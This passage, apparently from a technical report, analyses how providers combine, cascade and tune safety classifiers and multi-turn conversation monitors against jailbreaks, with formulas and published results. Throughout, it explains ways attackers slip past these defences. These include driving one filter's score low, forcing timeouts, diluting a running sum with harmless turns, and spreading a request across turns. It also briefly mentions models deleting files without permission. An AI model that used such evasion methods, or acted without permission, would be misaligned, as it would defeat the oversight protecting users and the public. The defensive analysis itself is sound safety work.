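The team used the roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges mentioned earlier, in which testers had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They included only testers whose exchanges had never been used to train the classifiers, so the filters couldn't benefit from having learned a tester's habits. A language model graded each answer against a list of details a harmful answer would contain. An attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and the system never flagged it while the model was writing. Every filter and every combination had the team's usual threshold of 0.1% on WildChat.

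The probe combined with the small classifier let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly, even though running both takes more compute than adding a probe.

The likely reason is that the probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers did with each other. The team measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, so a difference in scale between two filters doesn't affect it. All the filters were trained on the same kind of examples, so the difference in agreement probably comes from their inputs. However, a correlation over all attack attempts is only indirect evidence about misses, because two filters can rank most attacks differently and still miss the same few.

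For each pair, the team picked the $\alpha$ that let through the fewest attacks in the same exchanges they used to report the result, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The effect should be small, because they fitted a single number to thousands of exchanges. Equal weights were also close to the best setting for the probe and the small classifier, so the benefit can't have come mainly from careful tuning. A greater concern is that nobody had adapted the attacks to the defence under test, which was also true of the replay by Sharma's team.

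The system that Anthropic went on to build for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses almost equal weights:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

It computes this only for exchanges that the probe has already found suspicious enough to pass on.

Equal weights are a sensible default for two filters of similar strength that score on similar scales, because small departures from the best ratio hardly change the ranking. They would work poorly for the yes-or-no verdicts of filters A, B and C, since a flag from C should count 1.7 times as much as a flag from B.

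### When a fooled filter outvotes a correct one

An average allows strong evidence from one filter to cancel evidence from another. This is useful for ordinary traffic, where averaging is meant to let a confident "harmless" verdict from the classifier correct the probe's false alarms. But an attacker can exploit the same effect to cancel a correct alarm.

Suppose a jailbreak disguises the text well enough to fool the classifier but leaves clear traces in the model's activations. The probe gives a logit of 4, which means a 98% probability of harm, and the classifier gives −6, or about 1 in 400. With Anthropic's weights the combined score is

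$$0.55 \times 4 + 0.45 \times (-6) = -0.5.$$

If the threshold is 0 (a round number for this example), the exchange passes even though one of the two filters was correct and nearly certain. Any classifier score below about −4.9 would have cancelled the probe's 4. Uncalibrated filters tend to be overconfident, so a score that low may not reflect real certainty.

The simplest repair is to limit how low a single score can go, which statisticians call clipping or censoring. With a floor of −2 for each filter, the same exchange gets

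$$0.55 \times 4 + 0.45 \times (-2) = 1.3$$

and the aggregator blocks it. If the attack had fooled the probe instead, so that the probe gave −6 and the classifier 4, the combined score would rise from −1.5 to 0.7. That only helps if the classifier gets to read the exchange at all, and in Anthropic's arrangement a low probe score prevents it.

The theory behind clipping goes back to Huber's *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965). Huber observed that a single likelihood ratio close to zero or infinity can overturn all the other evidence in a product, so he proposed limiting each ratio to a range between two fixed numbers before multiplying. He proved that this is the best strategy in the worst case, provided that the true distributions stay within a certain distance of the assumed ones. The most intuitive version of this condition, which *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax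 Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) calls $\epsilon$-contamination, allows a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the observations to come from any source.

A simplified version of this idea gives the floor a practical meaning. Assume that in a fraction $\epsilon$ of harmful exchanges the attacker has fooled the filter so completely that its scores look just like its scores for harmless text. If the filter reports a likelihood ratio $L$, the ratio that the aggregator should use is

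$$L' = (1-\epsilon)\,L + \epsilon,$$

which can never fall below $\epsilon$. A floor of −2 corresponds to $\epsilon = e^{-2}$, or about 14%. A provider that thinks attackers fool its classifier half the time should set the floor at $\ln 0.5$, or −0.7. High scores hardly change. With $\epsilon$ at 14%, a logit of 4 becomes about 3.9.

Huber's guarantee doesn't fully apply to jailbreaks, because it covers small deviations, and an adaptive attacker who has found a way past a filter can use it every time. The floor stops one defeated filter from cancelling out the others' evidence, but it doesn't help against an attack that fools all the filters at once.

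When a filter gives only yes-or-no verdicts, its measured miss rate limits how much its silence can count as evidence of innocence. In the three-filter example, the strongest silence is A's, at −2.29. The limit is only as reliable as the measurement. Qwen3Guard's detection rate fell from 99% on Karne's blunt requests to 40% on his indirect ones. At the test's 1% false-positive rate, the weight of its flag would fall modestly, from 4.6 to 3.7, but the weight of its silence would shrink from −4.6 to −0.5. An aggregator with weights from the blunt requests would therefore treat Qwen3Guard's silence on an indirect request as strong evidence of innocence when it is almost no evidence. Attackers try to produce silence, so a provider has good reason to give it less weight than its test data suggest.

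Clipping raises the false-positive rate if the threshold stays where it was. With a floor of −2 and a threshold of 0, the probe can block by itself whenever its logit exceeds 0.9/0.55, or about 1.6, however harmless the text looks to the classifier. Without the floor it would need more than 4.9 to overcome a classifier score of −6. Biologists whose questions upset the probe would notice the difference. In general, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, floor $c$ and threshold $t$, filter 1 blocks alone from a score of

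$$s_1 = \frac{t - w_2 c}{w_1}.$$

The provider can decide how sure one filter must be to block alone, derive a threshold from that, and then check the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. If the threshold were raised to 1, for example, the probe would need a score of about 3.5 to block alone. The check requires recorded combined scores, because the old threshold does not carry over to the new scale.

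An upper limit on a filter's score stops one odd spike from blocking a harmless exchange when the other evidence points against blocking. Attackers try to get low scores, so the limit barely weakens the defence when they fool a classifier, but it does prevent a very precise filter from blocking an exchange on its own.

Some providers may want a veto, which makes the aggregator block whenever one particular filter flags, whatever the total. A veto suits filters with very few false alarms, like C. In the example, the rule becomes "C, or both A and B", which caught about one percentage point more ordinary attacks than two of three but produced five times as many false positives. If attackers learned to evade A and B, their detection rates might fall to 30% and 20% while C still caught 60%. Two of three would then catch only 29% of attacks, while the rule with the veto would catch 62%. The false-positive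 rates wouldn't change, since the harmless traffic is the same. On the original figures, the veto's small gain in detection doesn't seem to justify the extra false positives, so its value lies almost entirely in protecting against a change in those figures.

### Filters that make the same mistakes

The sum of log-likelihood ratios counts evidence twice when filters share their errors, as two text classifiers may do with the same biologists. Independence implies that A and B wrongly flag together on 1% of 2%, or 0.02%, of harmless exchanges. Suppose the real figure is 0.4%, with everything else in the example unchanged. The false-positive rate of two of three then rises from 0.023% to 0.40%. A joint flag from A and B without C should count 4.3 instead of 7.3. Within a 0.1% allowance, the best fixed rule is now to follow C alone and catch 60%, exactly as if B didn't exist. (Shared misses do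 similar damage to detection.)

A provider can avoid the error by estimating the probability of each whole pattern of verdicts. It measures how often the pattern occurs among known harmful and known harmless exchanges, then takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies. The Neyman-Pearson argument still applies, because it requires independence only to split the total into separate terms. This method is manageable with three filters, which have eight possible patterns, but ten filters have 1,024, most of which will never appear in a set of labelled attacks.

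Kam, Zhu and Gray (1992), in *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, extended the Chair-Varshney rule with correction terms for the correlations between verdicts. The extended rule reduces to the original when all the correlations are zero. In full, it needs the correlation of every pair, every triple and so on, separately for harmful and harmless exchanges. Three filters require 4 correlations for each class and ten require 1,013, so a provider would have to ignore all but the pairwise correlations.

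With graded scores, a logistic regression on all the filters at once takes care of much of the problem, since it gives less weight to a filter that repeats what another has already contributed. A textbook case shows how much less. Let two scores be normally distributed with correlation $\rho$ among both harmful and harmless exchanges. Harmful exchanges score three standard deviations higher on one filter and two on the other. The best weights are then in the proportion

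$$(3 - 2\rho) : (2 - 3\rho).$$

In this example, the ratio of the stronger filter's weight to the weaker filter's is 3 to 2 if their scores are independent. The ratio rises to about 2.2 to 1 at a correlation of 0.3, and the weaker filter gets no weight at a correlation of two thirds.

Beyond two thirds its weight turns negative, which is correct for the data but dangerous in a defence. An attacker could then add alarming but irrelevant words to a request so that the filter flags it, which lowers the combined score and makes the request more likely to pass. A provider that fits weights jointly should therefore forbid negative ones and accept a slightly worse fit. More flexible combiners, such as decision trees, can learn similar reversals in places that are hard to find by inspection. Most libraries for training them can prevent the output from falling as any score rises.

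The choice between fixed weights and a trained combiner depends mostly on how many recent, varied attacks the provider has labelled. With a few hundred, fixed weights with floors are easier to check and harder to exploit. With many thousands, a combiner may find patterns that a weighted sum can't represent, but it will also learn the quirks of the attackers in the sample. Testing on attackers whose attempts were all kept out of training, as Cunningham's team did for their classifiers, gives a fairer estimate of performance than a random split.

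### Estimating and refitting the weights

A provider can measure the false-positive rate precisely from a million ordinary exchanges without anyone reading them, because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless. Labelled attacks are scarce because somebody has to produce each one or find it in the logs, and then judge it.

Scarce data has little effect on the weight of a flag. Suppose A catches 45 of 50 labelled attacks. Its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. Over that range, the weight of its flag changes only from 4.4 to 4.6, but the weight of the absence of a flag changes from −1.5 to −3.4. Small samples are therefore another reason to limit how much the absence of a flag can count.

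Very small counts also need protection against infinities. If C raises no false alarm on 1,000 harmless exchanges, the measured false-positive rate is zero and its flag gets infinite weight. Adding one imaginary false alarm and one imaginary correct silence makes the estimate 1 in 1,002, and the flag counts 6.4 again. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, uses the same device for panels of language models that judge which of two answers is better. A judge that was right $c$ times out of $n$ gets the weight

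$$\ln\frac{c+1}{n-c+1}.$$

Three correct verdicts out of three give 1.4, thirty out of thirty give 3.4, and a judge that nobody has tested gets zero.

Li also tested whether weak judges are worth keeping by comparing the full panel with its five most accurate judges on four benchmarks, which had between 38 and 174 judges. After calibration, the full panel gave better probabilities on all four. On RewardBench 2, its average log loss was 0.006, against 0.013 for the top five. Without calibration, dropping the weak judges sometimes worked better. The result fits the example, where the weakest filter raised detection from 60% to 87.6%, but Li's judges were choosing between two answers, not moderating content. Li's formula also uses a single accuracy for each judge. When harm is rare, a filter that never flags anything is nearly 100% accurate, so an aggregator has to estimate detection and false-positive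 rates separately.

Weights that fit one kind of harm can be wrong for another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations, with a 9% false positive rate. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, it flagged 54%, with a 10% false positive rate. A flag would therefore have a weight of 2.2 on the curated set and 1.7 on AgentDojo, and the absence of a flag would have a weight of −1.8 on the curated set and −0.7 on AgentDojo. A provider that guards against both weapons questions and attacks on agents should probably keep separate weights for each.

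The aggregator could try to do without labelled examples. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* estimates each detector's error rates by comparing it with the combined verdict of the others, using only cases where that verdict seems reliable. This works while the detectors make their errors on different cases. If a new jailbreak gets past every filter except one, the procedure counts that filter's correct flags as false alarms and lowers its weight when the provider most depends on it.

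Independent judgements avoid that problem, and a provider can collect them without having people label every exchange. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which an ensemble of specially trained models grades chatbots' answers, and people rate a small percentage of them to check the ensemble. A provider could label logged exchanges in a similar way. Human reviewers would be most useful on exchanges where the filters disagree strongly, since those best reveal which filter has stopped working.

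*AEGIS* (2024), from NVIDIA, automates the refitting. It treats several safety models as experts and raises or lowers their weights as feedback arrives from people or from another model. The weights eventually settle on the expert with the best record, though later feedback can change the choice. The provider can add new experts or remove poor ones while the system runs. A variant that adds random disturbances to the weights did better when the best expert changed over time. However, the method aims to match the best single expert, which is a lower standard than matching the best combination. It also learns only from feedback, so it can't learn from a successful jailbreak that no one notices.

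Changes to the filters also make old weights obsolete. *Opir* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 replaced the original 13 risk categories with 12 core categories and nine finer ones, so a flag from the new version covers different content. A provider should refit the weights after any such update and after each new family of attacks. It can check whether its refitting keeps up with new attacks by fitting the weights on attacks from before a certain date and testing them on later ones.

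Sometimes a filter returns no verdict because it has crashed or run out of time. A weighted sum counts the missing verdict as zero, which is reasonable if failures are random, but they may not be. If very long requests make the slowest filter time out, attackers will send them, and the aggregator should then treat the missing verdict as a reason to wait or to block.

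## Running cheap filters on everything and costly ones on suspicion

An aggregator can only combine scores that the provider has spent computing time to produce. If 100 of 10 million daily exchanges are harmful, a careful filter that runs on all of them spends nearly all its computing time on harmless text. A cascade avoids most of this computation by running a lightweight filter on everything and passing only suspicious exchanges to the careful one.

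### The procedure and its cost

A two-stage cascade works like this:

1. The first-stage filter scores the request and goes on scoring while the model writes its answer.
2. If the score stays below a low threshold, the user receives the answer with no further check.
3. If the score crosses the threshold at any point, the second-stage filter reads the exchange.
4. The aggregator blocks or delivers, using either the second score alone or both scores.

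Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of each kind. In the first, a small exchange classifier screened the traffic, and a larger one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 made the decision alone. In the second, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an activation probe screened the traffic, and the decision used the nearly equal weighting of both scores described earlier.

If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first escalates a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

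$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

In the first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. With $c_2$ set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which is the share the team reports. Running the large classifier on everything should therefore take 2.3 times as much compute as the cascade.

Halving the escalated share to 5% would have cut the total cost by only 12%, and even with no escalation the provider would still have paid for the first stage. Replacing the small classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run, saved more. With $c_1$ near zero and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the first cascade's cost. The team also reports a roughly eightfold reduction.

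| System | Traffic read by the second stage | Cost relative to the 2025 pair | Traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | no second stage | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | no second stage | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | about 10% | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | about 5.5% | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but most of the saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which would have cut compute about threefold even if it had read everything. The cascade arrangement accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. This is somewhat below the 2.3 from the formula, and rounding in the published figures may explain some of the gap. The probe-first system used about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, which includes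 the same threefold improvement.

The figures in the last row come from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic but did not act on the scores. Sharma's team found that the 2025 pair added about 24% to the cost of running the model. If that still holds, the probe-first system adds less than 1%, so computing cost is no longer much of a reason to leave traffic unchecked.

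### What the first stage misses

The second stage never reads an exchange that the first stage clears. The detection rate of the whole cascade is therefore

$$d = d_1 \times d_{2\mid 1},$$

where $d_1$ is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates and $d_{2\mid 1}$ is the share of those that the second stage then catches. If the first stage escalates 98% and the second catches 95% of them, the cascade catches 93%. A perfect second stage would raise this to 98% and no further. With a first stage that escalates only 80%, the provider could spend any amount on the second and still miss a fifth of the harmful exchanges.

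Filters that make the same mistakes do less harm in a cascade than when their scores are averaged. If the second stage would also have missed every exchange that the first stage misses, the cascade catches as much as the second stage would alone. A probe whose mistakes differ from the classifier's improves the combined score, but as a first stage it is also more likely to clear something the classifier would have caught.

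The first threshold has to be low for this reason. Cunningham's team set it so that the small classifier escalated the vast majority of attacks from their internal testing, regardless of how much harmless traffic it also escalated. They set the second-stage threshold in the usual way, to flag 0.1% of WildChat. A false alarm in the first stage triggers a second-stage check and perhaps a short delay, but the user still gets an answer.

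For the provider with 10 million exchanges a day, escalating 5.5% means 550,000 second readings to produce its 5,000 flags. More than 99 in 100 escalated exchanges turn out to be acceptable. A second filter can manage that workload, though nobody could run a product that refused 550,000 answers a day. Doubling the number of escalations would nearly double the cost of the probe-first system, because almost all of that cost is in the second stage, but the system would still cost about a quarter as much as the first cascade.

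The first stage also removes some false positives, because both filters must flag a harmless exchange before the user loses an answer, so the provider can make the second stage stricter. In a test on the recorded jailbreak attempts, a cascade of a probe and a small classifier let fewer attacks through than the classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation and the same 0.1% limit on WildChat. By the compute formula, this means escalating about 1% of exchanges. The production system escalates several times as many, which gives it a better chance of catching attacks unlike the recorded ones.

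How much the first stage misses is hard to measure from ordinary traffic. Suppose it clears two of the 100 harmful exchanges each day. If the provider sent 100,000 randomly chosen cleared exchanges a day to the second stage, the sample would include a missed exchange about once every seven weeks. Estimates of $d_1$ therefore have to come from deliberate attacks, and they hold only for attacks of a similar kind. Karne's probes, for instance, missed most of the indirect requests that the model answered. A lower threshold would have caught more, but Karne's figures don't show how many more.

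### Screening by topic

The first tier of OpenAI's cascade checks only whether a conversation is about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, while Anthropic's first stage already looks for signs of an attack. The GPT-6 Astra card describes two kinds of topical classifier, one that reads the model's activations and an updated version of the one used with earlier models. If either kind flags the content, OpenAI escalates it to the second tier, the reasoning model described earlier. This applies the "any" rule where false alarms do little harm.

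A topical filter probably resists some attacks better, because rewording a question about a pathogen to sound like routine research hides the intention but not the subject. To get past the first tier, an attacker would have to hide the subject too, for instance with agreed code words. The drawback is that the filter also sends every student's biology homework to the second tier, which uses more compute. Biology questions may be a small share of a general chatbot's traffic, but they could be most of the traffic for a company that serves laboratories, and the cascade would then save very little compute.

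OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives detection rates for an earlier version with the same two tiers. On deliberately difficult test cases, the two tiers together caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content. These combined rates don't measure how many of the misses never reached the second tier.

The card also reports separate results for prompts and for generated answers. In biology, the system caught 87.7% from prompts and 89.7% from answers. If the overall figure counts a catch at either point, checking both clearly helped, although the combined rate would have been nearly 99% if the misses were independent. In cybersecurity, the system caught 79.8% from answers alone, so checking prompts as well added less than one percentage point. This may be because a request for help with code looks much the same whether a defender or an attacker sends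 it.

### What happens after a flag

The simplest response is to refuse. If the flag comes before the model has written anything, the user gets a notice instead of an answer. If it comes later, the system stops the stream and the user keeps whatever has already arrived. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI's activation classifiers reduce how much gets through by pausing the stream while the reasoning model checks the content, though this also interrupts some harmless answers.

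Anthropic has added a milder response for Claude Fable 5, a model with unusually strong abilities in biology and cybersecurity. When a filter flags a request, the system passes it to a weaker Claude model, which was Opus 4.8 at the launch in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology and chemistry requests now go to Opus 5, while requests about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the filter again if the flagged message is still in the conversation. If users turn the handover off, a flag pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

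The handover lets the provider make a filter more sensitive and accept more false positives, because a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality. For instance, if a handover bothers people a tenth as much as a refusal, a threshold of 4.6 in the earlier three-filter example falls to 2.3.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company expects to be harmless but flags anyway, so that a minor jailbreak gets an attacker only requests within that margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity filters, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags routine coding and debugging more often.

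At first the filter flagged almost everything in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. By August the company had rewritten the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the filter, which cut biology handovers by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic doesn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

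Passing a flagged request to a weaker model is safe only if that model can't give the dangerous help itself, so it needs its own filters. With Opus 5, Anthropic again passes some flagged requests to a less capable model and blocks others.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that when a handover happens in the middle of an answer, the system keeps what Fable 5 has already written and the weaker model continues from there. The user then has the stronger model's opening, possibly including the passage that triggered the filter, so the filter still has to act early.

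An attacker can also tell from the handover that a filter fired. Developers can tell a filter's block from a refusal by the model, because Anthropic's programming interface usually names the category, such as biology or cybersecurity. Which filter caused a block is usually kept secret. Disclosing it helps honest developers choose another model, but it also saves an attacker some guesswork. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before any output. It now charges for them if the biology filter fired, or one of two filters that protect the company's own technology, which makes such guessing more expensive. Anthropic says the purpose is to disrupt coordinated attacks. Blocked cybersecurity requests remain free because the company charges only in the categories where its filters make the fewest false alarms.

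OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models. They also block more harmless prompts by mistake, so OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Human review takes too long to do before each answer is sent, so it mostly concerns accounts. When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may first run further automated checks and passes only certain cases to people. OpenAI also runs a separate monitor for actions that the model takes without permission, such as deleting files it wasn't asked to delete. If this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the work continues. This is sensible when the user is the likely victim, but it would be useless against a user who is deliberately misusing the model.

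This monitor runs alongside the model to avoid slowing it down, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. Its response also depends on the product. Tasks that developers run through the programming interface stop and can't be resumed. Some of those requests have no lasting conversation identifier, and for these the monitor can send an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

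### When a filter does not answer

A cascade needs a rule for when a filter crashes or takes too long. Delivering the answer anyway removes the protection, while blocking it interrupts the product. Bricken and his co-authors describe a blocking default for a related failure. If the weaker model that takes over flagged requests from Fable 5 is overloaded, or a developer forgets to set up the handover, the request stays refused. But this default applies only after a filter has flagged the request. Cunningham and colleagues don't say what their cascade does when a filter itself times out.

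If the second stage fails, the provider still has the first-stage scores. Refusing everything the probe escalates would raise refusals from 0.05% of traffic to 5.5%, or from 5,000 to 550,000 a day in the example. Handing those exchanges to a weaker model would be less disruptive. The provider could also keep a stricter probe threshold ready and let the probe decide alone during the outage, but it would then wrongly flag more harmless science exchanges. Delivering the escalated answers unchecked would be the worst choice, because an attacker could then try to cause an outage by flooding the second stage with suspicious-looking requests.

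A failure is harder to handle in the first stage. Sending all traffic to the second stage would multiply its normal load by 18, and few providers would keep that much computing power idle. They could check as much traffic as capacity allows, perhaps starting with accounts that have triggered filters before, and send the rest to a weaker model.

The failure may also go unnoticed. If a software error makes a probe return low scores for everything, users won't complain, because they all get answers. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and testing that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end. A provider can do this by regularly sending known attacks through the live pipeline. It can also watch the share of traffic that is escalated, because a sudden fall from 5.5% towards zero is more likely to mean a broken filter than a day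 without suspicious requests.

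## Monitoring a whole conversation

The filters and cascades described so far judge one turn at a time, meaning one message and the model's answer. A user can get around them by spreading a harmful task over several turns, so that no single turn looks bad enough to block. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites tests in which human attackers using several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that let through fewer than 10% of single-message attacks.

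### When a conversation is worse than its turns

Some users split a harmful request into separate questions, any of which a student might ask, so that only the combined answers amount to a forbidden procedure. Others start with a routine task and move towards something harmful in small steps that each follow naturally from the last. Others repeat a refused request, presenting it as fiction and then as research, until the model partly complies, and then ask for slightly more.

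Showing the filter earlier messages only partly helps. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that many filters can read the full history but don't relate the turns to each other in time.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this kind of failure Conversational Risk Accumulation and define it formally. Let $g(t_i)$ be the score that a filter gives turn $i$ alone, with threshold $\tau$, and let $G$ be a score that also uses the earlier turns, with threshold $\theta$. A conversation belongs to the class if it is harmful and

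$$\max_i\, g(t_i) < \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \max_i\, G(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}) \ge \theta.$$

Whether a conversation belongs to the class therefore depends on the turn filter as well as on the conversation, and a better filter makes the class smaller. A $G$ that flags everything meets the second condition, so its usefulness in practice depends on how many harmless conversations it also flags.

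### A running sum

The simplest conversation monitor adds up the evidence from each turn. The turn score then serves as an input and needn't be a verdict, which is also how *THRD* (2026), a defence that needs no training, uses its risk scores of 1 to 5. Let $x_t$ be the log-likelihood ratio of turn $t$, comparing harmful with harmless conversations. The monitor computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

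and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches the conversation threshold. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", and it goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on industrial inspection.

Suppose each turn of an attack scores 0.8, meaning it is about 2.2 times as probable in a harmful conversation as in a harmless one. A turn filter with a threshold of 3 passes every turn. A conversation monitor with a threshold of 5 adds up the scores and raises the alarm at turn 7, when the total rises from 4.8 to 5.6.

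The floor at zero stops a user from using harmless turns to push the sum below zero before an attack. Without it, 20 harmless turns worth −0.5 each would bring the sum to −10, and the same attack would then need 19 turns to reach 5, instead of the 7 it needs with the floor.

If only one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a conversation that triggers the alarm at a sum of 5.6 is still about 370 times as likely to be harmless as harmful. The sum would have to reach 11.5 for the odds to be even, which doesn't happen until turn 15 of this attack.

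### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold delays the alarm a little and makes false alarms much rarer. Suppose harmless turns add −0.5 to the sum on average, with a standard deviation of 1. (A true log-likelihood ratio with that standard deviation has exactly this average if the scores are normally distributed.) If turns are independent, a threshold of 5 gives about one false alarm in 940 harmless turns, and a threshold of 7 gives one in 7,000. With the higher threshold, the attack that adds 0.8 a turn would trigger the alarm at turn 9 instead of turn 7. The provider with 10 million exchanges a day would get up to 1,400 false alarms a day instead of up to 10,700. The real numbers would be lower, because many conversations end before the sum builds up.

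These figures depend on harmless turns pulling the sum down. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average log-odds in harmless conversations from each turn's log-odds. Harmless turns then contribute zero on average, so the sum drifts up and down at random instead of falling. With the same spread as above, it would reach 5 after about 38 harmless turns on average. The conversations in the paper's main test have only about five turns, too few for the problem to appear. A monitor for long conversations should subtract somewhat more than the average.

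An attacker can also deliberately lower the sum by mixing in harmless turns. If a harmless turn worth −0.5 follows every turn worth 0.8, the alarm comes at turn 29. The provider could limit how far one turn can lower the sum, as the aggregator does with a single filter's low score. With a limit of −0.2, the alarm comes at turn 15. But the limit would also apply to harmless conversations, and under the assumptions above it would raise their average turn from −0.5 to slightly more than zero. Every harmless conversation would then trigger the alarm if it went on long enough. A looser limit, such as −1, avoids this problem but has no effect on turns worth −0.5.

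Yan's team credit the statistician George Moustakides with showing that no other method detects a change faster than CUSUM in the worst case for the same rate of false alarms. This guarantee assumes that the scores change when an attack begins, and adding up turn scores can't help when they contain no evidence of one. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a running-sum monitor on attacks that express their purpose indirectly. The monitor caught 12.1% of the successful attacks and flagged 15.1% of the conversations that ended without a jailbreak, so its alarms were worse than random.

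### Early warning

An alarm is most useful before the model has given the harmful answer. Yan and colleagues measure this with the detection lead,

$$\text{lead} = c - t_{\text{det}},$$

where $c$ is the first turn in which at least two of three separate classifiers judge the model's answer harmful, and $t_{\text{det}}$ is the turn of the first alarm. An alarm at turn 4 for a harmful answer at turn 6 has a lead of 2.

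Their monitor, SafeDream, derives a risk score for each turn from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and keeps a running sum. When the sum is fairly high but still below the threshold, a small network simulates the next three turns, eight times with messages typical of attackers and eight times with messages typical of harmless users. If the simulated attacks raise the sum much more than the harmless continuations do, the monitor raises the alarm at once. The team tested versions without one or the other part:

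| Version of SafeDream | Average lead in turns | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Without the running sum | 1.49 | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| Without simulated turns | 0.53 | 75.4% | 10.2% |

The running sum gives about a third of a turn less warning and lowers the detection rate by 5 percentage points, but it cuts false alarms by almost half. WildGuard, an open filter that judged each turn separately, raised its alarm half a turn too late on average and flagged 22.4% of the harmless conversations. Even a false-alarm rate of 7.9% is about 80 times the 0.1% that providers aim for on ordinary traffic. However, the test was deliberately hard, since each harmless conversation was on the same topic as an attack.

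A monitor cannot detect an attack until the conversation contains some sign of its purpose. *Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures* (2026) describes a detector for which more than a third of alarms were false when it was given only the first three turns. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, recommends that monitors report the earliest point at which the harmful aim is identifiable. Measuring delay from that point would show whether an alarm came late because the monitor was slow or because the earlier turns contained no identifiable sign of harm.

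### Forgetting and sensitive subjects

If a monitor adds up the scores from every turn, a strange remark may still count against a user fifty turns later. Monitors usually avoid this by shrinking the running total at each turn before adding the new score. *HRGuard* (2026), a monitor for manipulation in relationships, multiplies the total by 0.85, so a turn's score loses half its weight in a little over four turns.

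Decaying the cumulative score lets patient attackers avoid detection. With a decay factor of 0.85, the attack that adds 0.8 a turn reaches the threshold of 5 only at turn 18, and an attack that adds less than 0.75 a turn never reaches it. In general, with decay factor $\lambda$ and threshold $\theta$, an attacker who adds less than $(1-\lambda)\,\theta$ per turn can continue indefinitely. In HRGuard's own tests, versions with and without the cumulative score triggered at similar points. Most alarms came at turn 2, before much score could accumulate.

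Long harmless conversations on sensitive subjects are a harder problem. Suppose each of a toxicology student's questions adds 0.3 to the sum, purely because of the subject. The sum passes 5 at turn 17, although the student is doing nothing they weren't doing at turn 1. The monitor counts the subject as new evidence every time, which is the same mistake the aggregator makes with two filters that share their errors. A correct $x_t$ would compare the turn with what harmless users say *after the same earlier turns*. The first question about poisons might then score 0.3, but the tenth would score almost nothing, because students who have asked nine often ask another.

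A monitor can learn some of this from training data. For every attack in their data, Yan's team had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation of similar length on the same subject, so that the monitor couldn't rely on the subject alone to identify attacks.

Li and colleagues' monitor, SpecGuard, uses explicit rules. It extracts 15 kinds of fact from a conversation, such as whether the user has set out a harmful aim, whether the model has supplied procedural detail and whether the model has effectively refused. It then checks for ten forbidden patterns, four within one turn and six across neighbouring turns. A pattern matches only if the model has given substantial help, so a student's alarming questions can't trigger the monitor by themselves. SpecGuard can also list the turns and facts behind each alarm, which a running sum can't easily do. The rules depend on accurate extraction of facts, and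 someone has to write a new rule for each pattern the ten don't cover.

### Three signals of accumulating risk

Mishra and colleagues' framework tracks three trends across a conversation, which correspond roughly to the three ways of spreading harm.

The drift signal compares the current state of the conversation with its opening. A small language model turns the user's initial purpose into a list of numbers $\mathbf{e}_0$ that represents its meaning, and does the same with a summary of the conversation at turn $t$. The signal is

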